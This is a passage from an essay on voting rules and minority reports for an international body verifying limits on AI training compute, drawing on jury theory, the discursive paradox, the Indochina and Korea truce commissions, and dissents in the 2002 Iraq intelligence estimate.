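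*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) replied that the model leaves out two features of real juries. The first is the mistrial. In many courts a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and if it splits, the prosecution may try again. A juror's vote then also matters when all the others want to acquit, and an insincere vote to convict would prevent a correct acquittal. The two considerations push a juror's vote in opposite directions, so under fairly general conditions jurors do best to vote as they see the evidence.

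The other missing feature is discussion before the vote. Jurors who want the same thing and can compare their evidence first don't have to guess what a colleague's vote would imply. Coughlan found that honest voting can be stable under either change, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. This restores the older view of unanimity, but only for jurors with broadly similar aims.

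Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". There is also evidence that being the decisive voter changes how people vote, whatever the theory recommends. *Pivotal Voting* (Davenport and Winet, 2022) concludes that the opportunity to tip a group's decision skews the outcome, in juries and elsewhere.

### Technical staff and state delegates

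Most of these assumptions describe technical staff better than they describe the people who sit on a council.

Whether a site performed more than 10^24 FLOP has a right answer, provided the agreement says how to count, and trained inspectors should get it right more often than chance. They can talk before voting, and they want roughly the same thing if the inspectorate gives them all the same standard of proof, so Coughlan's conditions hold fairly well. The remaining weaknesses are that inspectors rely on the same evidence and that some may worry about what their home governments will think. A secret ballot would help with the second.

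Council delegates usually vote as their governments instruct, and allies vote together for reasons unrelated to the inspectorate's report. If fifteen delegates have all read the same report, their votes also add little information about what the chips did. Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent, so it gives no reason to trust a council more on a technical question because it is larger.

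Jury theorems apply only when a correct answer exists before anyone votes, and some of a council's decisions may not have one. There may be no correct answer to how severely to punish a small violation, and even whether an exemption for medical research covers a run can depend on what the drafters left unsaid. The purpose of voting on such questions is to settle them in a way that governments will accept.

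Delegates also have different standards of proof, which gives some of them a reason to misreport their evidence. Suppose one member would accuse at 50% confidence and another only at 90%. At a site where a violation was initially as likely as not, the probability of a violation is 80% if two of three pieces of evidence point to guilt, and 98.5% if all three do. If only the first member's evidence points to innocence, reporting it truthfully leaves the second member unconvinced, while claiming that it points to guilt would win the vote. The second member knows this and discounts whatever the first says.

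Coughlan found that honest discussion breaks down in the standard model when members could still disagree after sharing everything. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, changed the model to allow for how consistent the pieces of evidence are with one another, and found many cases in which members share everything honestly even though they may disagree afterwards. This is somewhat reassuring for a council whose members differ moderately, but offers little reassurance if members have instructions to vote no.

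### Voting on the parts or on the conclusion

A violation usually has several elements. Suppose an agreement bans runs above a limit unless the verification body has authorised them. Three inspectors must decide whether a run exceeded the limit and whether it was unauthorised. There is a violation only if both are true.

| | Exceeded the limit? | Unauthorised? | Violation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
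| Inspector A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspector B | Yes | No | No |
| Inspector C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If three inspectors decide each question by majority vote, their findings can contradict each other even when each inspector's own views are consistent. They might find that the run exceeded the limit, that nobody authorised it, and that the operator did not break the rule against unauthorised runs over the limit, each by two votes to one. An accused government would quote the last vote, and its accuser would quote the first two.

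Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that it is not limited to majority rule. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members alike, apply the same rule to every question, and always produce a group opinion that is complete and logically consistent. Any voting rule must therefore give up at least one of these requirements.

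If the inspectors voted only on the parts and derived the conclusion from those votes, they would find the run above in violation. If they voted only on the conclusion, they would find no violation. The two methods have different error rates when the inspectors judge independently and are each right 80% of the time on each part.

| What happened | Accused when voting on the parts | Accused when voting on the conclusion |
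| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the limit and unauthorised (a violation) | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of the two (lawful) | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither (lawful) | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the parts catches more violations but also accuses slightly more operators who are innocent. The gap would change if the members were better at some questions than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends, roughly, voting on the questions that the members are competent to judge, and adds that it can matter to be right for the right reasons.

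A verification body has reason to vote on each element of an alleged violation separately, rather than on the violation as a whole. Engineers can vote on the FLOP total, and people who know the agreement can rule on whether the run was authorised. The accused party learns which element it has to contest. A delegate who wants to protect an ally must also say which element is missing, and falsely denying a meter reading is more embarrassing than voting against a violation without explanation.

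However, this method can find a state guilty when no inspector thinks it is. For example, there might be a third element, that the accused state was responsible for the operator. If inspector A doubts only that the run was unauthorised, B only that it exceeded the limit, and C only that the state was responsible, each element passes two to one and the state is found guilty. Before publishing anything, the inspectors should at least see how they voted on the conclusion, and if those votes contradict the result of voting on each element, they should re-examine the evidence.

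Someone must also decide what the elements are, and List and Pettit see no neutral way to do it. One member may start from the elements and accept the conclusion that follows, while another may be so sure the conclusion is false that they infer one of the elements is wrong. Negotiators should write the elements into the agreement, since an accused government would otherwise have a strong incentive to propose extra ones.

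Other ways to avoid the paradox are less attractive. A chair could settle contradictions, but the rivals would then fight over who becomes chair. The members could also discuss the case until their views line up along a single scale, such as from most to least suspicious. That would remove the paradox for an odd number of members, but nobody can order them to do it.

Requiring a larger majority also prevents contradictions, though it leaves some questions unanswered. List and Pettit report that with k questions, the group stays consistent if each answer needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For the two elements and the conclusion, that means more than two thirds, so ten votes would not be enough in a fifteen-member council. Ten members could find that the run exceeded the limit and ten that it was unauthorised, with only five finding both. The other ten would then reject the conclusion.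 Requiring eleven votes on each question prevents this. As the number of elements grows, the required majority approaches unanimity.

The problem can also build up over time. A council might decide in March that recalculated operations count towards the limit, accept in June that a site recalculated enough to pass it, and then vote in September that the site complied. Different coalitions could produce these three inconsistent results without any member changing its mind. A rule that earlier interpretations bind later cases would prevent this, but it would sometimes overrule the current majority.

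### What unanimity has going for it

On these figures, unanimity looks like a poor rule for any body that might include a partisan, yet states have decent reasons for repeatedly choosing it.

A verification body has no police force, so it relies on its members to comply voluntarily. Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, argue that this explains much of the popularity of unanimity. A sovereign state that loses a vote can refuse to obey, although most models of voting assume it won't. It will obey only if staying in the organisation is worth more to it than getting its way this time. If states would often defy majority decisions, members may do better to require unanimity, so that no state is given an order it intends to ignore. An AI agreement would be an extreme case, because a government that believes its rival is close to superintelligence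 may see little value in future cooperation.

Unanimity also protects against coalitions. If two of the three members are hostile, they condemn every lawful run under majority rule, but under unanimity the honest third member still clears 80% of them. The United States and China would each worry that the other might fill the council with its allies.

The argument I find hardest to dismiss concerns what members do after they disagree.

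If the three inspectors must be unanimous either to accuse or to clear, they reach the right verdict 51.2% of the time, the wrong one 0.8% of the time, and no verdict the remaining 48%. If they collect fresh evidence and vote again until they agree, they are right in 98.5% of cases, after about two rounds on average. Majority rule would give the right verdict in 89.6% of cases, after a single vote.

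This calculation favours unanimity because it assumes that new, independent evidence still exists, that every inspector is honest, and that a training run will not finish in the meantime. Still, research on juries gives unanimity some support. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy studied a rare set of real jury deliberations and came to seriously doubt the trend towards dropping unanimity in civil trials. A majority that can win at once has less reason to answer the member who disagrees.

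A compromise is to let members vote and veto separately. Under ordinary unanimity, a member may vote no because its evidence points the other way or because the decision would harm it, and either vote blocks the decision. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, show that majority rule with a veto does better than the usual unanimity rules. A member with contrary evidence can vote no without blocking the decision on its own, and a member that finds the result unacceptable can still veto it.

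A separate veto for each power would suit changes to the agreement itself, such as a lower compute threshold, where each one wants protection and may also have useful doubts. It suits accusations badly, because it is meant to stop decisions that leave a member worse off, and a correct determination of violation always does that to the guilty member. The veto would at least be public, so a government could not disguise protection of an ally as doubt about the evidence.

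### Matching the rule to the decision

Using one voting rule for every decision would be a mistake because some errors do more harm than others. A body can also use the standard of proof worked out earlier, F / (F + M), to decide how many votes to require, where F is the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from a missed violation. Suppose three independent inspectors visit a suspected site where the chance of a violation was 20% before they looked.

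| Votes for a violation | Chance that there was one |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% |
| One of three | 6% |
| Two of three | 50% |
| All three | 94% |

If missing a violation is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, an inspection is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above about 5%, so one vote is enough. If missing a violation is four times as bad as a short, needless pause, a pause is worthwhile above 20%, and two votes are enough. If a wrongful punishment is nine times as bad as letting a violation go, punishment is worthwhile only above 90%, which requires all three votes.

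The harms assumed in the example are guesses, and negotiators will disagree about them. A pause should require fewer votes than in the example if the run is large enough to produce a dangerous model within days, so one member might reasonably have the power to order a brief pause. A member could use that power to harass a rival, so the agreement should limit how often each member may use it. If a decision requires every vote, an accused state or its closest ally will block it.

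A council can replace unanimity with a large qualified majority that excludes the accuser and the accused, provided enough other members remain. This cannot work on a council of two, where a decision can only require one vote or both. Inspectors can still decide technical findings by simple majority, because a finding alone carries no penalty and the council can judge how much to rely on it from the size of the majority.

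The following allocation assumes a professional inspectorate and a council of about fifteen states.

| Decision | If the body wrongly acts | If the body wrongly fails to act | Suitable rule | Default outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause a run | Chips stand idle and a lawful project loses time | The run finishes and the developer has the model | One council member or the head of the inspectorate can order a short pause, a limited number of times a year; a majority can extend it | The pause ends on a fixed date |
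| Inspect a site | The operator loses time and may expose secrets | A hidden run continues and evidence disappears | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council stop it, with accuser and accused not voting | The inspection goes ahead |
| Find what the evidence shows | The council starts from a false picture | The council has no agreed facts | A majority of inspectors, voting on each element separately | The inspectors send their separate estimates to the council |
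| Determine a violation | A lawful project stops and its government may leave the agreement | Other parties stop trusting the agreement | Two thirds or three quarters of the council, with accuser and accused not voting | The inspectors get a deadline to collect more evidence |
| Punish | An innocent state suffers lasting harm and may retaliate | Cheating pays | Three quarters of the council, including states outside the accuser's alliance | No penalty, but closer monitoring continues |

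## Majority and minority reports in the truce commissions of Indochina and Korea

Commission members who lose a vote on a violation usually want to put their reasons in writing, and negotiators have to decide who will read them. The 1954 agreements that ended France's war in Indochina set unusually clear rules for this. India, Canada and Poland worked under those rules in Vietnam for more than eighteen years. Other commissions supervised the Korean armistice of 1953 and the Vietnam ceasefire of 1973 under rules that gave divided findings much less standing.

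### The rules agreed at Geneva

The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement fighting for Vietnam's independence, defeated the French army at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954. Two months later a conference at Geneva, with Britain and the Soviet Union as co-chairmen, ended the war. The agreement drew a temporary line near the 17th parallel and gave the French forces 300 days to move south of it and the Viet Minh's army 300 days to move north. Neither side could bring in reinforcements, add to its weapons, build new bases or join a military alliance. Elections in 1956 were to reunite the country.

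The conference assigned supervision to a communist country, a Western one and a neutral chairman. Belgium was the original choice for the Western seat, but the Chinese and Vietnamese would not accept a colonial power, so Canada took its place, according to Legion Magazine's *The peacemakers*.

Articles 41 to 43 of the *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954; full text in "The World and Japan" Database) set out how the three-member commission handled disagreement. Under Article 41, the commission could adopt most recommendations "by majority vote". The Indian chairman had a casting vote, but a tie was possible only if a member abstained. Proposals to amend the agreement had to be unanimous.

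Article 42 required unanimity on violations "which might lead to a resumption of hostilities" and named two kinds: an army's refusal to move to its own zone, and an armed incursion into the other side's zone, waters or airspace. Smuggled weapons were not on the list, so on a plain reading two members could find that a party had imported them.

If India, Canada and Poland could not agree on an Article 42 question, Article 43 required them to send "a majority report and one or more minority reports" to the members of the Geneva Conference. They also had to inform the conference if a party ignored a recommendation or obstructed their work. The drafters therefore gave each country a veto over the commission's decisions on these questions, but not over its reports. Poland could stop the commission from deciding that North Vietnam had invaded the South, but it could not stop India and Canada from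 reporting that view to the other governments.

In practice, the veto extended to investigations. Blumenthal, in *ICC*, a 1968 article about the sister commission in Cambodia, complained that the Indian chairmen used majority votes for procedure but wanted unanimity before investigating anything. In Vietnam too, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, the inspection teams needed unanimity before any activity and seldom got it in time. No article of the Vietnam agreement required this. One member could therefore prevent the collection of evidence, and a minority report was of little use without evidence to report.

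### How a complaint reached the co-chairmen

The commission had fourteen fixed teams, seven in the North and seven in the South, at ports, airfields and border crossings. Every team had two officers from each member country. Smaller mobile teams were supposed to cover the gaps between them.

If someone complained in 1955 that local officials were stopping villagers from leaving for the South, either party could request an investigation, or the commission could start one itself. A team would go to the district, question witnesses and ask for documents. It was entitled to move freely along the coast, the frontiers and the demarcation line, but elsewhere it needed the local commander's consent. If the team's members disagreed about what they had seen, Article 38 required each of them to send separate conclusions to the commission. The commission would then tell the parties what to do about the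 problem, and if either party refused, the commission could inform the Geneva Conference.

Polish members had several chances to delay an inspection. Słowiak (2014), in *Working with the Enemy*, used Polish archives and Canadian documents to describe their methods. When an inspection might embarrass the North, they raised repeated procedural questions to give the local authorities time to prepare. The Indian chairman could still sway a partisan member at that stage. If the chairman agreed with the Canadians that the team should leave at once, the Poles usually gave way because they did not want to be seen opposing the other two delegations.

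The Polish delegation also disciplined its inspectors. Warsaw had given its officers lower ranks than their colleagues, so a Polish captain might share a team with a Canadian major and an Indian colonel, and some captains deferred to the higher-ranking officers. A few had to go home after "signing politically incorrect reports", in the words of a Polish inspection. They had apparently agreed with their colleagues about what they saw. A formal right to dissent is less valuable if a government can punish its inspectors for agreeing with the others.

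Canada, like Poland, had a side. It instructed its delegation to be objective, and the delegation did vote to censure South Vietnam. But Słowiak found in the Canadian documents that Canada's policy for the region also included support for strong anti-communist governments. Canadian diplomats later had trouble remembering any Polish vote against North Vietnam, according to the historian Brendan Kelly's introduction to *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023). That is one side's testimony, but the Polish archives support it, showing that Poland's political line was to defend communist interests.

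The conference to which the commission reported ended in July 1954 and left no permanent office, so the commission's reports went to the two co-chairmen, Britain and the Soviet Union. They could circulate the reports, publish them or send a joint message to the parties, but any step stronger than publication required both to agree. A Clemson University bibliography lists the eleven routine reports that Britain published, covering 1954 to 1961. Canada added a minority judgment to the fourth in 1955. Blumenthal wrote that the reports simply went into the files, because nobody could debate them unless the conference met again, and calling a meeting would require Soviet support.

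### The special report of June 1962

North Vietnam began a major armed campaign against the southern government in 1959. The South asked the United States for help, and American military aid rose steeply from December 1961. Each side complained to the commission about the other.

On 2 June 1962 India and Canada sent the co-chairmen a special report that found both North and South Vietnam at fault. It found that North Vietnam had sent armed and unarmed men, weapons and supplies into the South for attacks on the army and government there, and had allowed its territory to be used as a base for them. It also found that South Vietnam had broken the agreement by accepting American military aid, and that South Vietnam and the United States had a de facto alliance.

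The majority considered the northern violations proved "beyond reasonable doubt" in specific instances. That is the standard for a criminal conviction and about as demanding as a verification body is likely to set. The two halves of the report fell under different voting rules. Armed incursions into the South came under Article 42, so the commission could not decide on them without Poland's agreement, while a finding on imported weapons needed only two votes.

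Poland dissented, rejecting the case against the North and blaming the crisis on American intervention. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the evidence was good enough and partly about which violations mattered most. India, the commission's chair, wrote a refutation of the dissent on the same day, and the American State Department later printed both statements with the majority's report, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

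Some critics thought Washington had influenced the result. In *The Furtive War*, a book strongly sympathetic to the communist side, Burchett claimed that the United States published a "Blue Book" of accusations in December 1961 partly to press the commission into adopting a report based on it. The timing makes that possible, but the commission had already recorded southern complaints about subversion in its report for the year from February 1959, long before the Blue Book. The report it later adopted also condemned American aid, which a commission controlled by Washington would hardly have done.

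The British and Soviet governments then had to decide what to do with the report. Hansard (1962) prints the two notes that Britain sent to Moscow. In the first, on 14 June, Britain endorsed the commission's conclusions and proposed a joint message. Britain wanted the co-chairmen to ask the commission to deal quickly with southern complaints about subversion and to consider posting mobile teams on the borders. It also suggested that London and Moscow publish the report together on 21 June.

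The Soviet Union had not replied by that date. On 23 June Britain announced that it would publish the report alone, although it still expected Soviet comments, and it released the text in London two days later. One reason it gave for not waiting was that newspapers had already printed incomplete accounts.

Britain was also selective. The majority had found violations by both Vietnams, but the proposed joint message concentrated on those of the North. In its note, Britain pointed out that northern subversion had started well before the increase in American aid, and it presented the aid as a defensive response. That may be a fair account of the causes, but it is the British government's argument and goes further than a finding about specific violations. The report's other recipient had not answered by the time Britain announced publication.

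Kelly judged that the report made no difference to the fighting. It did not lead to regular findings either. According to Lansdowne and colleagues, Canadian and Indian members completed a legal report on northern subversion in 1963, but India refused to release it for two years. India had fought a border war with China in late 1962 and wanted good relations with Moscow, North Vietnam's other main backer. Canada and India held two of the commission's three votes, but Canada could not release the report without India, which held the chair.

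Meanwhile, the Polish delegation was talking to North Vietnam, the government the commission was investigating. Maneli (1963), a senior Polish member, described conversations with North Vietnamese officials and the Soviet ambassador about the investigations in a cable to Warsaw.

### February 1965: India votes with Poland

In early February 1965, American and South Vietnamese aircraft bombed North Vietnam after a communist attack on an American base at Pleiku. India and Poland sent the co-chairmen a special message on 13 February. They treated the raids as evidence of a violation of the Geneva agreement and asked the co-chairmen to consider an urgent appeal to everyone concerned to reduce tension. Canada appended a minority statement.

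Nobody disputed that the raids had taken place, since the American and South Vietnamese governments had announced them. Canada did not condone the raids, but it argued that India and Poland had left out the reason for them, which was North Vietnam's continuing campaign in the South. The earlier special report and the unreleased legal report of 1963 both supported Canada's account of that campaign. India had helped write both reports, but it now signed a message that concentrated on the bombing.

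The two sides agreed about the event but differed over how much of the history belonged in a report about it, so more inspection could not have settled the disagreement. If the commission had agreed beforehand to include all outstanding complaints in every special report, as it more or less did in 1962, the Canadian statement would have been largely unnecessary, and Poland would presumably have dissented again.

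The co-chairmen also reversed positions. In March the Soviet Union proposed a joint message condemning the United States. Britain would not sign it but published the special message with the Canadian statement attached.

By then the commission was losing access to half the country. In March, North Vietnam told the commission that it was no longer welcome in Hanoi and that nobody could protect its staff there from American air attacks. The seven fixed teams in the North left. That same month, the United States began sustained bombing of the North and landed 3,500 marines at Da Nang. The commission remained until January 1973 but had very little to do.

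The Vietnam commission's members had considered closing it. Blair Seaborn, the Canadian commissioner in Saigon, wanted his country to withdraw, but the two Vietnams, the great powers and the co-chairmen did not want to draw attention to the collapse of the Geneva agreement. Canada's seat was also useful because Seaborn could travel to Hanoi without attracting much attention. From 1964 he had carried American messages there, although these visits did not change North Vietnamese policy.

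### The Vietnam commission of 1973

The Paris agreement of January 1973, under which American forces left Vietnam, created a new commission with two anti-communist members, Canada and Indonesia, and two communist members, Hungary and Poland. The commission had no neutral chairman with a casting vote.

The protocol required all four members to agree on any report. If they did not, the commission had to forward their different views, "but these shall not be considered as reports of the Commission" (CVCE, *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam*, 2001). This reversed the Geneva arrangement, under which India and Canada could send a majority report in 1962 as an act of the commission, with Poland's objection attached. Under the 1973 rule, if three members had agreed that an attack took place and the fourth had denied it, both accounts would have had the same official status.

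The commission also differed in reporting to the parties to the ceasefire: the United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the communist government that claimed to represent the South. If it found a serious violation that it could not deal with, the four were to "hold consultations to find a solution", so the accused government would help decide what to do about the accusation. An international conference was also supposed to meet, but the Paris agreement left the conference and the commission to work out their relationship later.

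The work was also dangerous. The commission's roughly 1,160 staff worked in teams across South Vietnam, where fighting continued. On 7 April 1973 ground fire brought down a commission helicopter over communist-held territory, killing a Canadian captain and eight other members. In June communist forces seized two Canadian officers, questioned them as spies and held them for 18 days.

Canada had joined on condition that it could leave if the commission proved ineffective. Its delegation, under the diplomat Michel Gauvin, began describing violations and the behaviour of other members to the press, which journalists called an "open mouth" policy. This was a sensible response to the protocol, under which a divided finding could not be a report of the commission. A newspaper story might reach more people than a set of "different views" in the files of four governments. But publicity could not make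 Hungary and Poland sign anything, and it cannot have made them more willing to investigate.

At the end of May, the Canadian government announced that it would withdraw by 31 July because the commission was not doing the job Canada had joined it to do. The detention of the two officers came later and was not the cause. Iran took Canada's seat, and the commission lasted until April 1975, when North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon.

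The commission did better with prisoner releases than with ceasefire violations. Its members helped arrange the release of more than 32,000 prisoners, including about 500 Americans, according to Legion Magazine. Both sides wanted their own people back, and inspectors could check names against agreed lists.

### Korea: two against two

The Korean armistice of July 1953 had produced a similar balance. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland for the supervisory commission, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral country as one whose forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. The commission again had no chairman to break a tie.

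Each side could replace worn-out weapons but could not add to its stock, and all replacements had to pass through named ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. Teams with equal numbers from the two pairs of countries watched the ports. A team could report as a whole, and individual members could also report, but the armistice classed individual reports as "informational only". The commission sent its findings to a joint military commission of officers from the two former enemies, who could also disagree about them.

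The inspections burdened the United Nations Command more than they did North Korea. The United Nations Command brought its supplies by sea through large southern ports, where the teams could watch them arrive. North Korea could receive weapons overland from China at places where no team was present. When the United Nations Command asked for inspections at other sites in the North, the Polish and Czechoslovak members could block them. By the spring of 1954, the Swedish and Swiss members and their Polish and Czechoslovak counterparts were sending out contradictory accounts of how each side was treating the inspectors, and the Swedish and Swiss governments were looking for a way to leave the commission.

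On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. The teams left the southern ports in June, and those in the North left as well. A year later the Command said it would no longer observe the ban on new types of weapons. In early 1958 American forces brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

The armistice has lasted many decades longer than its inspections. Both armies were strong enough to inflict very heavy losses on an invader, and neither depended on a Swedish or Polish report for its safety. The supervisory commission still has a small camp on the demarcation line.

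| | Korea, 1953 | Vietnam, 1954 | Vietnam, 1973 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia | India, Canada, Poland | Canada, Indonesia, Hungary, Poland |
| Who could break a tie | Nobody | India, except where the rules required unanimity | Nobody |
| Standing of a divided finding | Reports by individual team members were information only | Majority and minority reports both went to the conference | Members' views went forward, but not as reports of the commission |
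| Recipients | Officers of the two former enemies | The Geneva governments, through Britain and the Soviet Union | The parties to the ceasefire |

### Why the commissions failed

Majority voting alone probably would not have saved any of the three commissions. The voting rules did delay inspections, and one partisan member is enough to defeat a unanimity rule. But the 1954 commission had the same rules and the same three members in its successful first year as in its later failures. It could issue divided findings in Vietnam, yet it did little better at keeping weapons out than the Korean commission, which split two against two. These cases are a weak test of what a voting rule can do elsewhere, since two come from the same country and all three from the Cold War.

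Lack of access was probably the bigger obstacle to finding anything out. Both North and South Vietnam kept the inspectors away from ports and airfields when illegal cargo arrived, according to the Government of Canada, and the mobile teams never worked as planned. Canadian naval officers patrolled the coast in boats that the two governments supplied, and rarely saw anything like an arms shipment. A team might get permission to search a ship only after the crew had unloaded it, when even three honest members voting by simple majority would have had trouble establishing what it had carried.

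A lack of funding made matters worse in Cambodia, where the governments that should have paid for the commission did not, so its three members paid instead. Blumenthal thought this was why its mobile teams were short of even land transport.

The commission's lack of enforcement power is not a fully convincing explanation for its failure. It had no troops and could not impose fines. Słowiak (2019), in *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam*, points out that its only means of pressure was a letter to the co-chairmen. In the first years that was sometimes enough, because both Vietnamese governments wanted to avoid bad publicity, and the arrival of commission officials could stop a violation. The threat stopped working when both sides came to care more about winning than about being seen to observe the agreement.

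That change of aims is the most important explanation. France and the Viet Minh had both wanted France to leave. South Vietnam had never accepted the Geneva agreement, and its leaders refused to hold the elections of 1956 because they expected to lose. The North then turned to subversion and armed revolt. France, which had signed for the southern side, withdrew and left North Vietnam as the only member of the joint military commission meant to settle everyday problems. By 1960 neither Vietnamese government had much reason to preserve the truce, and each had a powerful supplier of weapons.

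Verification can work even when a party is reluctant to comply, as the movement of civilians in Vietnam in 1954 and 1955 shows. The agreement entitled people to choose which half of the country they lived in, but local officials in the North tried to hold many of them back. They refused travel permits, kept information from villagers and staged protests for the inspectors to see. The commission did not stop all of this, but according to Słowiak, its documents recorded 892,876 people moving south and 4,269 moving north. France and the United States deserve most of the credit for these numbers because they supplied the ships and aircraft. However, the northern government disliked public scandal as well as the departures, and inspectors could exploit that ambivalence.

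The regrouping of the armies went better still. The French had to leave Hanoi within 80 days, the district around Haiduong within 100 and the port of Haiphong within 300. The Viet Minh had to leave areas in the centre and south on a similar timetable, also ending by day 300. Each side therefore held territory the other wanted until close to the end, and a large force that stayed in a city was easy to see. The commission watched the transfers, helped with exchanges of prisoners and dealt with incidents. Negotiators who want an AI agreement to survive its first year could copy this timetable fairly directly. Each power might shut down or open up one group of data centres at a time, and move to the next only after inspectors had confirmed that the other had done the same.

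### What the minority reports were worth

The Geneva rule preserved a finding that Poland would otherwise have blocked. In 1962 Britain could publish a report in which India, a neutral country, accused North Vietnam of specific violations. The report was more credible because it also accused South Vietnam. Canada could have accused North Vietnam on its own at any time, but few governments would have paid attention. India's signature made the report valuable because India generally tried not to provoke Hanoi.

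Both sides attacked India for how it used that position. Canadian officials thought it avoided hard conclusions about the North for the sake of compromise. The Polish official Chodorek reported to Warsaw that Ha Van Lau, North Vietnam's liaison officer with the commission, had accused it of following American orders through its Indian delegate. These complaints do not prove that India was impartial, but its votes in 1962 and 1965 show that neither bloc could count on India the way the communist bloc could count on Poland.

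The rule also forced dissenters to explain themselves. Poland had to reject the 1962 findings under its own name, and India could respond. Canada had to admit in 1965 that it was not defending the bombing. Under the 1973 protocol, a member could also send its views, but there was no majority report to answer, so the parties received competing national statements.

Minority reports did make inaction more respectable, because a government that disliked the majority's conclusion could point to an official document that rejected it. London had the Canadian statement in 1965, and Moscow had the Polish one in 1962. But the co-chairmen were free to do nothing even without a dissent. Moscow, for instance, could have withheld its consent to a joint message even if all three members had signed the report.

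An AI agreement could keep the Geneva rule but fix two of its faults. Under that rule, a single member could prevent an inspection, so members should have the right to dissent only after the inspectors have gone in. India, as chairman, could also withhold a finished report for two years. A fixed deadline, after which the majority's text and any dissent go automatically to every party, would end the chairman's power to delay reports.

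The rule would suit MIRI's September 2025 draft much better than its November one. On the September draft's fifteen-member council, several countries allied to neither the United States nor China could sign a majority report, which would lend it some credibility, as India's signature did in 1962. The November council has only the United States and China, so a disputed finding would produce one American report and one Chinese report. The governments in Vietnam received similarly divided reports in 1973, though they also had Indonesia to say which account it believed.

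## Writing disagreement into a technical report

The minority reports on Vietnam came from diplomats and officers who represented governments. In a verification body with a professional inspectorate, disagreement would often begin among the technical staff, before any government had seen the evidence. P and Q, the inspectors at the site with 2,000 chips, have to report to the council. P thinks there is an 80% chance that training exceeded the limit, and Q thinks there is a 31% chance. The form of their report determines whether the council learns that they disagree and what they disagree about.

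### Five ways to print a disagreement

| Form | What P and Q might send | What the council learns | What it cannot tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agreed text | "The evidence does not show whether training exceeded the limit" | What both inspectors will sign | Whether either was convinced |
| Graded confidence | "There is a 56% chance that training exceeded the limit" | How strong the evidence looks overall | Whether the inspectors agree on the figure |
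| Footnote | "One inspector thinks slow code explains the missing time" | Which claim is in dispute | The reasons, and often the name |
| Signed dissent | A page by Q on why the test of the code matters | The reasons, and who holds them | Whether they would survive a full analysis |
| Full minority report | Q's own calculation, from meter readings to FLOP | Where the two calculations part | How many colleagues side with Q, unless the report gives the number |

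Graded confidence looks the most scientific of these but can mislead the most. The 56% is the average of P's and Q's estimates, but the council would see the same number if both inspectors had independently estimated 56%. Both inspectors would then be unsure, whereas here P is very confident and somebody should find out why. If the standard of proof were "more likely than not", the average would also lead to a finding that Q rejects.

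A text that all the inspectors agree on is the hardest for an accused government to exploit, because there is no rival version to quote. But requiring agreement gives the most reluctant inspector control over the wording.

### The American estimate on Iraq, October 2002

American intelligence agencies used nearly all of these forms in their joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, a document of about 90 pages that they finished ten days before the Senate voted to authorise war.

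The main technical dispute was over aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy very large numbers of them, made of a strong alloy and 81 millimetres across. The CIA thought they were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, thought they were casings for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, agreed.

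Readers of the estimate could see both views. In *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the summary at the front, INR explains in two long paragraphs that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department has one sentence in brackets, directly after the majority's claim that the tubes and other purchases were "compelling evidence". In a short note, the Air Force's intelligence director doubts that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

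The dissenters were right about the tubes. After the invasion, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, found in its *Case Study* that the tubes matched the alloy and exact dimensions of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

INR and the Energy Department were less accurate about the programme as a whole. INR believed Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that the programme had restarted, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. No other agency gave those reports much weight, and the documents behind them turned out to be forgeries. An Energy Department analyst later admitted to the commission that the department "didn't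 want to come out before the war" and deny that the programme had restarted.

A senator who counted agencies would therefore have seen only one dissent from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. But the Energy Department and the rest of the majority had reached that conclusion for different reasons, and each doubted the other's reasons. This is the voting paradox described earlier. A one-page table of each agency's view on each piece of evidence would have shown the disagreement within the majority.

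The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons, largely because of a single informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made his story up. A confidence level expresses only how sure the writers are, so readers could not tell from it how few independent sources the agencies had.

### Why the dissents changed so little

Most people never saw the dissents and caveats, because the government left most of them out of the shorter white paper it published, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006). A Senate committee later compared the two versions, and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes its findings. The white paper omitted the classified version's statement that there was "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. It also omitted the Air Force's objection about drones, although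 the Air Force had the main responsibility for analysing them. Phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" were removed, which presented opinions as facts. Officials told the committee's staff that they had cut these phrases "purely for stylistic reasons".

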